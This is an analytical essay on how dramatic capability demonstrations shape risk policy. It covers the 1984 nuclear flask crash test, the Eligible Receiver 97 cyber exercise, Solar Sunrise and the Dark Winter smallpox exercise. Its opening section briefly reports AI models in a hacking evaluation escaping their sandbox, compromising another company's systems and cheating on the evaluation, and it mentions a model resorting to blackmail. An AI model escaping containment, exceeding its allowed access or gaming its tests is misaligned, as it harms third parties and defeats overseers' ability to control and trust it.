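# How dramatic capability demonstrations shape AI risk policy, and what they distort

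## What a capability demonstration proves and what it leaves open

On 17 July 1984, Britain's state electricity company ran a driverless train into a steel flask on a test track in Leicestershire. The flask was of the type that carried spent nuclear fuel around the country. It held when the train hit it at about 100 mph, in front of more than 300 invited reporters and photographers.

A capability demonstration is an event staged to show an audience that a harmful act is possible. For example, a red team (people assigned to attack a system or misuse a model to find its weaknesses) breaks into a military network, or a laboratory wrecks a generator by remote command. An AI company shows its model finding zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to those who could fix them, in every major operating system. Such events have moved governments more than written reports have, sometimes usefully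 and sometimes towards the wrong remedy. They matter more now that the developers of frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given date, stage them too.

A successful demonstration proves only that specific people, with specific equipment and under specific conditions, could do something at least once. It doesn't show how often attempts succeed. A model that breaks into a test network once in a thousand attempts can produce the same video as one that does it every time.

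Benchmarks and controlled trials provide measurements that the video lacks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score. A controlled trial compares people with and without an AI model to measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with the tools they already had. The result can depend heavily on the task chosen. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares two biological studies. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, 153 participants did laboratory work, and access to models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether they completed it. Someone who had only seen a novice produce a good protocol could easily have wrongly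 assumed that the model would help as much in the laboratory.

A safeguard bypass, or jailbreak, gets a model to give output that its developer has blocked. Demonstrating one proves that the block can fail. It similarly leaves open whether the output would help anyone do harm, and often nobody has checked.

Real incidents differ from demonstrations because nobody stages them. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing an internal hacking evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face. This is stronger evidence than most demonstrations provide, since the defences that failed belonged to a working company that had not agreed to be a target. But the case is unusual. According to OpenAI's preliminary account, relayed by CSIS, the models obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation,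 and it's hard to infer from that how a criminal gang with the same models would fare.

Another kind of demonstration is the exercise, a rehearsed crisis in which officials respond to events that are partly real and partly scripted. Every exercise rests on scenario assumptions, which the organisers decide in advance and do not test. If the script opens with the power grid already down, the exercise can show a good deal about how ministers handle a blackout, but nothing about whether hackers can cause one. Participants may wrongly believe they have learned both.

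### Experiments and displays

In a 1988 paper, the sociologist of science Harry Collins used the train crash to distinguish experiments, whose results are uncertain when they begin, from displays, which organisers have rehearsed to succeed and put on to convince other people of what they already believe. The two can look alike on television. *Discovery experiments and demonstration experiments* (Berry and Popescu, 2023) draws a similar distinction in physics, putting experiments in which a new instrument opens up a realm that nobody could explore before in a separate category.

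The train crash was meant as a display. *Nuclear Fuel Flask Train Crash* (1984), the Central Electricity Generating Board's brochure and technical pack for the day, says the purpose was "to demonstrate its confidence" in how it moved spent fuel. The Board's engineers had already run computer calculations and crashed scale models, and the flask stayed intact in every model test. They predicted a peak force about half that of the standard international drop test, in which a flask falls nine metres onto an unyielding surface. The flask used in the crash had already been through that drop in March, according to The Railway Magazine's *When British Railways deliberately crashed a train*. The prediction was about right. *Smash Hit! Magnox Lesson for Today* (Tso, Vince and Young, 2007) puts the peak force at 29 meganewtons in the crash and 75 in the drop test. Hundreds of millions of people saw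 the crash on television, but few of them had heard of the more severe drop test.

The Board ran the full-size test because critics had questioned whether models were enough. It had resisted such tests because of their cost, but eventually gave in. Its chairman, Walter Marshall, told the cameras afterwards that if this did not persuade people "they're not going to be convinced by anything". *Crash!* (Collins and Pinch, 2002) takes the quotation from the Board's own film. A booklet from the time, found in a box at the National Railway Museum and featured in the museum's *Operation Smash Hit*, is titled "The CEGB Proves its Point".

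A Greenpeace spokesman argued in a radio interview, LBC/IRN's *Nuclear cargo train crash tests fixed* (1984), that the tests were rigged. Collins and Evans give more specific complaints in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002). There were no rails beyond the point of impact, where they might have pierced the flask. The wagon under the flask also had no wheels, which might have dug into the ground and made the blow worse. The Board disclosed both facts in its technical pack, which lists the removal of the wheel assemblies and predicts that the locomotive will run off the end of the track.

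It isn't clear that these changes mattered, either. The Board calculated that the wagon had little influence on the peak force, and its engineers had laid the flask in what they considered the worst possible position. But television viewers had no way to judge any of this, and Collins and Evans think it was misleading to suggest they could. A larger omission was that the demonstration tested only a collision in an open field. It didn't test long tunnel fires or deliberate attack, which were the conditions the flasks were least fit for according to a review Greenpeace commissioned in 2006, the subject of *Nuclear waste transport incident could spread radioactivity over 100km*.

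A dramatic demonstration can also make a technology look worse than it is. In December 1984 NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration crashed a remote-controlled Boeing 720, with 75 dummies aboard, to demonstrate a kerosene that was supposed to reduce fires after otherwise survivable crashes. The aircraft burned and the newspapers declared the fuel a failure. But the crash had been harder than planned (a steel pylon went into one of the engines), the fire was much less severe than it looked, and specialists judged that some passengers could have got out. In Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins* (2015), Collins calls the general pattern "distance lends enchantment", meaning that the further people are from the real scientific work, the more decisively right or wrong it looks to them.

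Rehearsal weakens a capability demonstration less than it weakened the Board's case. The Board claimed that the flasks were safe in transport, and one favourable crash can't establish a general claim like that. A red team claims that a break-in is possible, which one success proves, however many times the team practised. But rehearsal does undermine any further conclusions the audience draws about how often the attack would work, how much skilled help it needed, and how it would go against a defender who didn't know the date in advance.

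### The path to harm

A capability leads to actual damage through a path to harm, a chain of five steps that each have their own probability. Somebody must have the capability, get access to the target or the materials, intend to do harm, and carry out the plan outside a laboratory, and then the defences must fail. CSIS makes a similar point with the image of a ladder. A state or a criminal organisation already has many of the rungs, a novice has few, and an AI model adds some of the missing ones. The probabilities therefore depend on the actor, so the same model can be a serious concern with one actor and nearly irrelevant with another.

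Take a group whose intent is not in doubt, so that four steps remain. The numbers are invented.

| Step | Before the demonstration | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Access | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Execution | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Defences fail | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All four together | 0.003 | 0.015 |

The demonstration has persuaded observers that the group probably has the capability. Their estimate of the risk has risen fivefold, but only to 1.5 percent. Both figures are correct, and people on opposite sides of a policy argument will tend to quote different ones. Even if the demonstration had made the capability certain, the estimate would reach only 3 percent, because the probabilities of the other three steps have not changed.

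This arithmetic makes several assumptions, above all that the steps are independent, which they often aren't. A model that finds software flaws may well also help to exploit them and evade detection. If, along with the higher capability, the probability of execution rises to 0.6 and that of defences failing rises to 0.8, the total is 0.048, sixteen times the starting figure. But if the demonstration frightens defenders into fixing things, and the chance that defences fail drops from 0.5 to 0.1, the total returns to 0.003. Strictly, each step's probability should be conditional on all the earlier steps having happened, which is hard to estimate.

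The table also covers only one group making one attempt by one route. If fifty such groups acted independently, each with a 1.5 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 53 percent, up from 14 percent before the demonstration. So a low probability at the bottom of the table can still mean a high overall risk when the capability is cheap and widely available. These probabilities also don't measure how severe the harm would be.

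Engineers do this sort of calculation with real data when they have it. Alongside the flask crash, the Board's programme included a study of 1,535 km of route and a decade of accident records, with 672 loaded journeys a year. Tso and colleagues report that an accident as severe as the staged one would happen about once in 75,000 years. That figure was more useful than the film for judging how much to worry about the trains. For most of the harms that capability demonstrations concern, though, no such records exist, and people fill in the later steps by judgement or leave them out.

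### Overreaction and under-reaction

An overreaction is a response whose downsides outweigh the harm it could be expected to prevent. An under-reaction is a failure to take measures whose expected benefits outweighed their downsides. Both are judged on what was knowable at the time.

If the attack in the table would cost $10 billion, a 1.5 percent chance of it means an expected loss of $150 million, and a measure that halves the risk is worth up to $75 million. Officials who turn down that measure at $20 million have under-reacted even if no attack ever comes, while those who spend $500 million on it have overreacted even if it stops an attack the following year. These amounts include harms as well as spending, such as a vaccine's side effects, halted research, or the loss of a useful product.

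"Knowable" is a stricter standard than "known" because it covers whatever officials could have found out by asking, such as how many attempts the red team needed or which parts of the scenario the organisers had assumed. It doesn't cover what became clear only years later.

A government can make both errors in response to a single demonstration, by spending heavily on the step the film showed while neglecting a cheap fix for a later one. The dollar figures also make the test look more precise than it is. For rare catastrophes, reasonable estimates of the expected harm may differ tenfold, so a firm verdict is possible only where costs and benefits are far apart, which they aren't in some of the cases.

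### The eight cases

The cases run from 1997 to 2026. Four come from cyber and biological security: a red-team attack on US military networks, a smallpox exercise, the generator test, and a group of cyber exercises that changed little. The other four concern AI: demonstrations about biological weapons, an experiment in which a model resorted to blackmail, Anthropic's display of Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skills, and a safeguard bypass that led to an export ban. These cases are useful because each has an identifiable event, officials who had the chance to respond, and enough of a public record to separate what the organisers showed from what they assumed.

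This way of picking cases is biased, because demonstrations that had no effect are mostly forgotten, and some were only ever shown in classified briefings. Suppose ten of a hundred demonstrations changed policy. If a historian finds all ten but only two of the other ninety, demonstrations will seem to work 83 percent of the time, when the true rate is 10 percent. Including a group of exercises that changed little corrects for this only slightly, since even those were prominent enough to leave records. The selection probably also leaves out demonstrations that led someone to fix a flaw quietly. The eight cases are therefore reasonable evidence about how a demonstration comes to influence a government, but very poor evidence about how often that happens.

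## Eligible Receiver 97: the exercise behind US military cyber defence

The earliest of the eight cases began on 9 June 1997, when the US Joint Chiefs of Staff opened a five-day exercise called Eligible Receiver 97. It was one of a series the chairman used to test how the Defense Department handled sudden crises, and most of the people who had to respond got no warning. It was the first exercise of its size to deal with an attack on computer networks.

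The attackers were a red team from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service. George Smith's sceptical article *An Electronic Pearl Harbor?* (Issues in Science and Technology, autumn 1998) quotes a speech in which John Hamre, as deputy secretary of defense, put their number at "30, 35 folks". The NSA's director, Lieutenant General Kenneth Minihan, told senators that there were fewer than 50 and that he had given them a couple of months (Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, *Cyber Attack*, 1998). At an event transcribed in the Atlantic Council's *Lessons From Our Cyber Past* (2012), John Campbell, the Air Force general who took on the follow-up, remembered about six months of preparation.

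The team could use only hacking tools that anyone could find on the internet, and it had to obey US law. It was also supposed to avoid using inside knowledge, as far as NSA employees could. During the preparation, the team left a harmless file in each network it entered to prove it had been there, which Campbell called a marker file. The organisers then worked out what a hostile government could do with that access and wrote a crisis scenario around it.

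In *Eligible Receiver 97*, Martelle (2018) reconstructs the exercise's plot from declassified documents. North Korea, Iran and Cuba try to force the United States to change its policies towards them. In the first phase, their hackers attack power grids and 911 emergency phone lines in American cities. In the second, they attack the networks that generals use to command their forces. The third phase, unknown to the public until Martelle's account, is physical. Armed groups attack satellite tracking stations in Guam and Hawaii, take four civilians hostage, and hijack a ship, the MV National Pride. Martelle thinks role-players may have acted out the hijacking at sea, although the catalogue entry for the slides describes their events as entirely fictional.

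According to Minihan, officials were well into the exercise before it was clear that hackers were involved, because the events looked like terrorism or mechanical breakdowns. Each afternoon they watched a professionally made news bulletin about the day's invented events. Campbell said the exercise "scared the hell out of" a lot of people.

### What was real, argued and assumed

In a 1999 briefing, *Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97*, the Joint Chiefs' staff labelled the attack on defence networks "Actual" and the attack on power and phone systems "Simulated". Many later accounts left out this distinction.

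The red team really did break into defence networks. Its priority targets were the Pentagon's main command centre, the Defense Logistics Agency, and the commands responsible for the Pacific, space, transport and special operations. The team got into many computers, changed and removed data, and interrupted email and phone service. Keith Abernethy, who chose the targets, said in a video made afterwards that they had the defenders on the run by the third day. *Eligible Receiver 97-1*, a set of Department of Defense slides from the beginning of July, shows that technicians were still restoring systems. By then the NSA had handed over 80 percent of its list of vulnerabilities and expected to finish the rest by 1 August. The 1999 briefing doesn't give the number of failed attempts.

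The exercise also showed that nobody was responsible for coordinating the defence of the department's networks, and that officials had little ability to detect attacks or work out who was behind them. But the organisers tested only some of the people who would matter in a real crisis. Byron complained in *Observation Report* that they gave no explicit role to the Joint Staff's strategy and policy office, where he was a senior officer. When his colleagues tried to explain the policy implications of a strategic attack by a foreign country, others dismissed this as "irrelevant to the exercise". The exercise therefore revealed a good deal about how operational staff react to intrusions, but much less about how a government would decide that another state was attacking it.

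The power grid is a different case, because the red team argued that it could cause blackouts but didn't cause any. The briefers wrote that the simulated attacks used real vulnerabilities in the industrial control systems that run power equipment, and that the necessary knowledge came from public sources. Hamre said in his speech that "we didn't really let them take down the power system", but "we made them prove that they knew how to do it." Smith fairly objected that the Pentagon refused to publish the proof. The NSA's specialists probably knew what they were talking about, and a plan can identify where an attacker would get in. But it can't establish whether the grid's operators would notice the attack, switch to manual control, or restore power within an hour, and the utilities didn't take part in the exercise.

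Retellings made the claim stronger. Hamre himself told the Council on Foreign Relations that America's infrastructure was "wide open to disruption". Sobczak (2015) wrote in *A cyber wake-up call rings on after 18 years* that the red team "cracked critical infrastructure systems", and Martelle credits the team with showing it could compromise civilian infrastructure networks. Readers of these accounts could easily think that the NSA had hacked the power grid.

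By Smith's account, the red team's attack on 911 involved an imagined internet message telling as many people as possible that the 911 system had failed. The team assumed that people would panic, call 911 to check, and overload it across the country. Smith gave three reasons to doubt this. People would be more likely to hear about a nationwide failure from television than from the internet, which reached far fewer homes. Many internet users had already seen plenty of hoaxes. And a large share of the inner-city residents who relied on 911 weren't online. These objections don't rule out a local overload, and the briefers described the phone attack as based on an actual vulnerability, but the organisers didn't test how people would behave.

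The plot depended heavily on these untested parts. The hostile countries wanted blackouts and phone outages to make the American public demand action and to push the government into concessions. The red team had shown that outsiders could get into military computers, but almost all of the evidence on the much larger question of whether they could coerce the United States by computer came from the script.

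### Solar Sunrise

On 1 February 1998, less than eight months after the exercise, intruders began breaking into the Defense Department's unclassified computers. They used a well-known flaw in Solaris, an operating system common at military bases. They planted a program to gather data, returned later to collect it, and obtained many passwords. Investigators called the case Solar Sunrise.

The intrusions were alarming because US forces were preparing for possible strikes on Iraq, and some of the connections came through computers in the United Arab Emirates. The intruders reached only unclassified systems, but the military used those to manage transport, pay and supplies. Early in the investigation, Hamre told President Clinton that the intrusions might be the first shots of a real cyber war, according to The Irish Times' *Cyber attack reveals need for more security*.

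It is hard to tell how confident officials were in this theory. The Register reported that Hamre and others became convinced that Iraq was responsible. Hamre himself says in DVIDS's *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers* that after about a week they thought it was probably hackers but couldn't be sure because of the overseas connections. The Joint Staff's briefing similarly describes a coordinated strategic attack as the worst case and hackers as the most likely explanation, partly because nobody had damaged the systems or made harmful use of the data.

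Tracing the intruders took most of the month. They had routed their connections through other computers, including some at Harvard and other universities, so each trace led only to the previous relay. Investigators needed legal permission at several of these points. Eventually a court let them intercept data, which helped them get warrants to search two homes in Cloverdale, a Californian town of about 5,000 people. Agents caught one teenager in the middle of a break-in. He and another 16-year-old confessed in front of their parents and told the agents about a third hacker, in Israel. Israeli police arrested Ehud Tenenbaum, a teenager who called himself "The Analyzer", on 18 March, and the two Californians got probation.

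CBS News reported at the time that a Pentagon spokesman called the Israeli's work the most organised and systematic attack the department had seen. Kevin Ziese, a computer scientist who had investigated earlier intrusions for the Air Force, called the hackers "ankle-biters". Both descriptions could be accurate if the department had faced few good attacks or had not noticed them.

The exercise may have made the Iraqi theory more believable. Its participants had recently spent several days in a scenario where scattered computer failures turned out to be the start of a campaign by hostile states. But a military build-up in the Gulf would have worried them even without the exercise, and it was reasonable to take the possibility seriously for a few days.

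They also had a contrary precedent. In 1994 two young British men broke into computers at the Air Force's Rome laboratory in New York State. When one of them copied data to a machine in Latvia, investigators assumed somebody in eastern Europe was after sensitive information. The machine turned out to be another relay, and one of the intruders was a 16-year-old who ran a bulletin board from home. In June 1998 Smith asked to interview Hamre or a subordinate about how the 1994 break-ins differed from the recent ones. A Pentagon spokesperson refused, saying that none of the top officials then dealing with the issue had held the same job in 1994.

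Solar Sunrise was better evidence than the exercise in one respect, because the attackers had no permission and no NSA training. They confirmed that the department's unclassified networks were easy to enter. The briefers naturally asked what "determined and sophisticated" attackers could do. The incident also supported an easier remedy, which was to install patches promptly. According to The Register, a patch for the Solaris flaw had been available for months.

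### The Senate hearing and the 250,000 attacks

Minihan described Eligible Receiver to the Senate committee on 24 June 1998, alongside George Tenet, the director of central intelligence. Both called it a wake-up call. Minihan also said the country should perhaps consider adding threats to information infrastructure to its definition of weapons of mass destruction.

Minihan argued that nuclear weapons require knowledge, a lot of money and materials that are very hard to get, that biological weapons are cheaper and their materials easier to get, and that information attacks need knowledge and even less money. This is a sensible argument that more people could attempt an information attack. But weapons of mass destruction are distinguished by the destruction they cause, and Minihan said only that strategic information attacks had "the potential to be devastating". Smith replied that viruses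 and hacking tools "can't reduce cities to cinders". He was clearly right on the evidence of the exercise and Solar Sunrise, where the demonstrated harm consisted of altered data, interrupted services and a lot of repair work.

Other parts of the testimony were more careful. Tenet said that, as far as he knew, no foreign government or intelligence service was behind the incidents in the news. He could name two cases connected with political violence abroad, one involving email at Sri Lankan diplomatic posts and the other Mexican financial websites, and neither had damaged its targets. He also mentioned at least one active effort to target US information systems, which he could discuss only in secret. He agreed with Senator Joseph Lieberman that nobody should panic, and said there was still time to get ahead of the problem. When Lieberman asked whether the agencies had enough money, Tenet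 said they were getting what they asked for but would need more later.

Tenet and the committee's chairman, Fred Thompson, also said that Defense Department computers had suffered 250,000 attacks in 1995, a statistic that had been circulating for two years. The figure was an estimate by the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs many of the department's networks. DISA had received reports of about 500 incidents that year and believed that people reported only 0.2 percent of intrusions, or one in 500, so it multiplied 500 by 500.

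Congress's audit office, the General Accounting Office (GAO), had published the estimate in May 1996. Route Fifty's *Cyberattacks on DOD networks are rising fast* (1997) gives the GAO's recorded total as 559, which at the same ratio would make about 280,000. The uncertainty in the ratio matters much more than this difference. A summary of GAO's *Information Security* (1996) gives the share of attacks detected and reported as one in 500, but the report's own executive summary, GAO (1996), gives it as one in 150. At that ratio, 500 reports would imply 75,000 attacks, less than a third of the published estimate.

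Neither ratio is easy to check, because the missing incidents are the ones nobody reported. Ziese, who considered the 250,000 figure bogus, also said that the reports included honest mistakes by legitimate users and harmless uses of "finger", an internet command that returned a person's name and perhaps a phone number. The estimate counted each report as 500 incidents, so if 100 of the 500 reports were false alarms, it would be too high by 50,000.

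DISA had some better evidence that attacks went unnoticed. It had attacked the department's own systems 38,000 times as a test, and according to Tenet it got in 65 percent of the time and 63 percent of the attacks went undetected. These figures support the view that the true number of intrusions was far above 500, but they come from attacks by professional testers, so they don't show how many outsiders were trying to get in.

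The GAO's estimate of attacks on Defense Department computers gradually lost its caveats as people repeated it. The GAO wrote that the department "may have experienced as many as" 250,000 attacks, and that nobody could readily determine the exact number. AP reported in 1996 that hackers infiltrated Pentagon computers more than 160,000 times a year, a figure obtained by multiplying the 250,000 by the 65 percent success rate in DISA's tests. At the hearing, Thompson still called the 250,000 figure an estimate, but Tenet said that a recent study had found that the department's systems "were attacked a quarter of a million times in 1995".

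### How much the exercise caused

The exercise's clearest result was the Joint Task Force – Computer Network Defense, a military unit that the Defense Department set up in December 1998 to coordinate the response to attacks on its networks. Campbell, who commanded it, said in 2012 that the exercise was "the whole reason" it existed. He had made a slightly weaker claim in Route Fifty's *DOD set to fight hackers both foreign and domestic* (1999), where he said that the unit grew out of the exercise and that Solar Sunrise reinforced awareness of the problem.

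Eligible Receiver and Solar Sunrise are hard to separate, as a favourite anecdote shows. Hamre called about 30 people into the defense secretary's conference room and asked who was in charge. Nobody answered until someone nudged Campbell, who raised his hand. Campbell places the meeting in the aftermath of Eligible Receiver, while Jason Healey and Karl Grindal, writing for the Atlantic Council, place it after Solar Sunrise. Either way, the department had known since June 1997 that nobody was in charge of cyber defence, and it still had no commander for it when the teenagers broke in the following February.

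The department had already been writing about "information warfare" in secret for years before the 1997 exercise, starting in 1992, according to the Hoover Institution's *US Cyber Command's First Decade*, and the Air Force had activated a squadron for it in 1995. Healey and Grindal credit that squadron with inventing INFOCON, the scale of alert levels for networks, which the exercise then helped spread to the rest of the military.

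The exercise probably mattered less on the civilian side. The Marsh commission, a presidential commission on critical infrastructure, was already at work when Eligible Receiver took place. The organisers briefed it on 26 June 1997, less than two weeks after the exercise ended and in time for its report that autumn. President Clinton followed with a directive on infrastructure protection in May 1998. In his written statement to the Senate, Tenet praised the exercise as a wake-up call, but he credited the commission's report and a secret intelligence estimate with providing the impetus for activity across government.

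Most plausibly, Eligible Receiver showed the department that it had a coordination problem, and Solar Sunrise made fixing it urgent. According to the Joint Staff's own briefing, the intrusions confirmed the exercise's findings and increased the pressure for a quick response. The department might well have created a similar unit after February 1998 even without the exercise, but its officials would have had to discover the problem during a real incident and argue about it afterwards. If Solar Sunrise had not happened, they might have discussed the problem for much longer before acting.

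Military leaders argued a lot over how to organise cyber defence. According to the National Security Archive's *Joint Task Force Computer Network Defense 20 Years Later* (2019), the armed services' operations deputies wanted to expand an existing centre in Texas, but the Joint Chiefs chose a new task force beside DISA in the Washington area. The Navy objected to giving it automatic authority over the networks of forces under attack, and to a draft charter that gave both top jobs to Air Force officers. Campbell thought the project would probably have failed without Hamre's protection. The resulting task force was small, with 23 authorised posts.

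The task force changed its name and its superiors several times. In about 2000 it took on offensive operations and became Joint Task Force – Computer Network Operations. In 2004 the department split the work again, with one organisation defending and managing its networks and another handling attack. It merged both into US Cyber Command in 2010, and in 2018 Cyber Command became a full combatant command, level with the command responsible for nuclear weapons. US Cyber Command's *Our History* traces this line back to Eligible Receiver. That lineage is real, but much of what Cyber Command became has little to do with the week-long exercise in 1997. Foreign governments' hacking grew enormously in the meantime, and so did the military's interest in doing its own.

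### The red team's restraint and the fading of attention

Participants' answer to critics who found the exercise overblown was that the red team had held back. Abernethy said the team "only played about 30%" of what it could have, and it "could have been a lot worse". Minihan told senators that a real enemy would have ignored the law, used every tool available, taken more time and kept its team together for longer.

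This reply is a good one for the military networks. If a few dozen people with public tools could do so much there, a foreign intelligence service could presumably do more. But the team had advantages too, since its members were specialists from one of the best hacking organisations in the world, had months to prepare and faced no risk of arrest. The reply is much weaker for the grid and the 911 system. The team held back there, so nobody knows what would have happened, and its restraint doesn't prove that the result would have been worse.

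Smith also pointed to the interests of people who raised the alarm. A main author of a 1997 Defense Science Board report, which called for spending $580 million on computer security research, was an executive at SAIC, which sold computer security. Such conflicts of interest were a good reason for the independent assessment with published results that Smith proposed, but they don't show that the warnings were wrong. Declassified records have since confirmed that the attack on the grid was simulated, as Smith suspected, but that the attack on the Pentagon was not.

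By the standards of the previous section, the task force was not an overreaction, because it cost little and addressed a problem that the exercise had demonstrated. The verdict might be different if the government had acted on the suggestion about weapons of mass destruction. There is a stronger case that the department did too little about ordinary maintenance. The briefers had listed poor security practices among the causes of the red team's success, and months later two teenagers broke in through a flaw that administrators could already have patched. Smith argued in 1998 that the time spent on frightening scenarios would be better spent on basic computer security, which would have been good advice even for someone who fully believed the scenarios.

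Herbert Lin, a cyber policy scholar at Stanford, complains instead that the alarm didn't last. He told Sobczak in 2015 that the exercise set off a "flurry of activity", but then two wars and a hundred other priorities took over, and cyber security rose and fell in importance with the latest news story. Lin also said that if the hackers in a large military exercise win too quickly, the organisers tend to restart the exercise and restrain them so that everybody else can get on with their training. He considers this reasonable, but readers of the final report may have no idea how much damage the hackers could have done.

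In 2012, Campbell and two other early cyber commanders found that most of the controversies of their time, including basic questions of command, were still unresolved. In November 2014 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs ordered the creation of another headquarters to defend the department's networks. The new headquarters, JFHQ-DODIN, was meant to create "unity of command", according to its *Our History*, and became fully operational in January 2018, more than twenty years after Eligible Receiver.

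## Dark Winter: a smallpox exercise and the vaccination campaign that followed

By 2001 John Hamre, who had dealt with Eligible Receiver and Solar Sunrise as deputy defense secretary, was at the think tank CSIS. He proposed an exercise there about a biological attack. Dark Winter took place on 22 and 23 June 2001 at Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington. In this tabletop exercise, the players sat around a table, received news of an invented crisis and argued about what to do.

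Tara O'Toole and Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins University wrote the Dark Winter exercise with Randy Larsen and Mark DeMier of ANSER, a research institute, according to the organisers' page at the Center for Health Security. Sam Nunn, a former senator, played the president. James Woolsey and William Sessions played their former roles as heads of the CIA and the FBI, and Frank Keating, the governor of Oklahoma, played himself. Working journalists questioned Nunn at a mock press conference, and about 60 people watched. Pitt Med, the University of Pittsburgh medical school's magazine, reported that the room was lit like a Broadway stage.

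The organisers chose smallpox, which had killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century before a global vaccination effort wiped it out. The last case was in 1978. About 30 percent of patients died, and doctors had no treatment. The United States had stopped routine vaccination in 1972, so few Americans were still immune. Only two laboratories, one American and one Russian, officially kept the virus, but the Soviet Union had secretly produced it by the ton as a weapon, and nobody could be sure where all of it had gone.

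### The script

In the scenario, terrorists release smallpox around 1 December 2002 in shopping malls in Oklahoma City, Philadelphia and Atlanta, infecting 3,000 people. The players met as the National Security Council on three dates in the story. The final script, *Dark Winter* (Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense, 2001), gave them these figures.

| Date in the story | US cases | Deaths | Vaccine left |
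|---|---|---|---|
| 9 December | 20 confirmed, 30 suspected | none reported | 12 million doses |
| 15 December | 2,000 in 15 states | 300 | 1.25 million doses |
| 22 December | 16,000 in 25 states | 1,000, including 200 from the vaccine | none |

At the last meeting O'Toole, playing a health official, showed a chart of how the 3,000 original cases could grow to 30,000, then 300,000, and by 6 February 3 million, with a million dead. The slide's notes described the numbers as "highly speculative". CIDRAP News' *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response* (2002) reports that this was the worst case, with no new vaccine and no systematic containment, and that the players also heard that health experts expected to contain the epidemic.

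The script assumed that the attackers had already obtained the virus, grown enough of it and spread it successfully in three cities. On one slide, players read that anyone with the virus would face "no major technical problems" in growing and releasing it. But in a memo in the same script, the FBI judged that making such a weapon would far exceed the abilities of any known terrorist group, and concluded that a state was probably involved. The other clues pointed to Iraq. Iraqi troops were massing near Kuwait, a Soviet smallpox scientist had reportedly taken a job in Iraq, and a defector whom officials considered highly credible blamed the Iraqi government, although there was no forensic evidence.

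### Ten infections per patient

The tenfold growth on O'Toole's chart came from assuming that each patient would infect ten others. O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby based this number on European outbreaks between 1958 and 1973, and wrote in *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"* (2002) that such assumptions "were not intended to be definitive mathematical predictors or models". They may have thought ten was cautious, since a slide shown to the players gave a historical range of 13 to 20 infections per case.

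Most published estimates are lower. The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people one patient infects when nobody is immune and nobody takes countermeasures. Raymond Gani and Steve Leach, of a British government laboratory, estimated from three centuries of records that smallpox's R0 had usually been between 3.5 and 6. They expected 4 to 6 in a modern outbreak, with perhaps 10 to 12 for a short time, before doctors recognised the disease and hospitals took precautions. They wrote that estimates of 10 to 20 came from atypical outbreaks. CIDRAP News describes their work in *Early in a smallpox outbreak, each patient could infect 10 to 12 more* (2001). *Modeling Potential Responses to Smallpox as a Bioterrorist Weapon* (Meltzer, Damon and colleagues, 2001) used 3 in a model built largely at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

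Small differences in this number matter a lot because the growth compounds. If 3,000 people catch the disease in the attack and each patient infects R others, generation *n* has 3,000 × R^(n−1) cases.

| Infected by each patient | First generation (the attack) | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (Dark Winter) | 3,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 | 3,000,000 |
| 5 (middle of Gani and Leach's range for today) | 3,000 | 15,000 | 75,000 | 375,000 |
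| 3 (Meltzer and colleagues) | 3,000 | 9,000 | 27,000 | 81,000 |

If each case infects 5 people instead of 10, the third generation of cases is four times smaller and the fourth is eight times smaller. If each case infects 3, the fourth generation is 37 times smaller than on the chart.

Even these rows assume no response to the epidemic. Nishiura, Brockmann and Eichner (2008), in *Extracting key information from historical data to quantify the transmission dynamics*, estimated that only about 24 percent of infections happened before the patient's rash appeared. If each patient would otherwise infect six people, perfect isolation from the start of the rash would cut that to about 1.4, and the fourth generation would have fewer than 9,000 cases. Real isolation would be far from perfect, especially in a frightened city. But officials in the exercise learned of the attack on 9 December, before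 most of the 3,000 would have fallen ill, so most of the spread to the second generation would have happened after officials knew.

The record of real outbreaks is mostly reassuring. *Transmission patterns of smallpox* (Bhatnagar, Stoto and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 51 outbreaks in Europe and North America after 1945. The median number of people infected by each initial patient was 2, and the median outbreak had four cases. These figures understate the danger of a modern attack, because many people in those years had been vaccinated as children, and health workers isolated patients and vaccinated their contacts. The number infected by each initial patient also varied widely, from 0 to 38. Among the outbreaks described in detail, the median was 1 for those that stayed in the community and 12 for those centred on hospitals.

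The assumption that each patient would infect ten others was therefore reasonable for an unrecognised case in a hospital, but much less reasonable for four generations of a national epidemic. J. Michael Lane, a former head of smallpox eradication at the CDC, said in Scientific American's *Uncertain Threat* that patients rarely infected more than two or three people, and called the scenario's lack of effective isolation "totally unrealistic". The article also describes exceptions, such as a German hospital patient in 1970 whose stay led to 19 other cases, including a man who had only walked into the lobby by mistake.

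The vaccine shortage hardly depended on the disputed estimate of how many people each patient infected. By 15 December in the exercise, all 2,000 cases came from the original attack, and about 90 percent of the vaccine was already gone. A million doses had gone to each of the first three states, half a million to each of twelve others, and 1.75 million to the military. With 12 million doses for about 280 million people, a president who wanted to vaccinate widely would have run out quickly whether the estimate was three or ten.

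### From the exercise to a vaccination plan

Nunn described the exercise to a House subcommittee on 23 July 2001. He later told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that "our lack of preparation is a real emergency", according to NTI, the security organisation he co-chaired. But relatively few people paid attention until the attacks of 11 September. Vice President Dick Cheney then watched the videotapes and asked for a briefing, which O'Toole and others gave him that month. Pitt Med reports that the government ordered new vaccine "within the week".

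This timing suggests a strong effect, but the magazine's account comes from a profile of O'Toole and her colleagues, whom the university had just recruited. The government had also started work before the exercise, whose script mentions an existing CDC contract for 40 million doses, with the first deliveries due in 2004. The anthrax letters, a real biological attack, followed in October 2001. By March 2002 the manufacturer, Acambis, was under contract for 209 million doses, and the stockpile eventually reached about 300 million, enough for everyone in the country.

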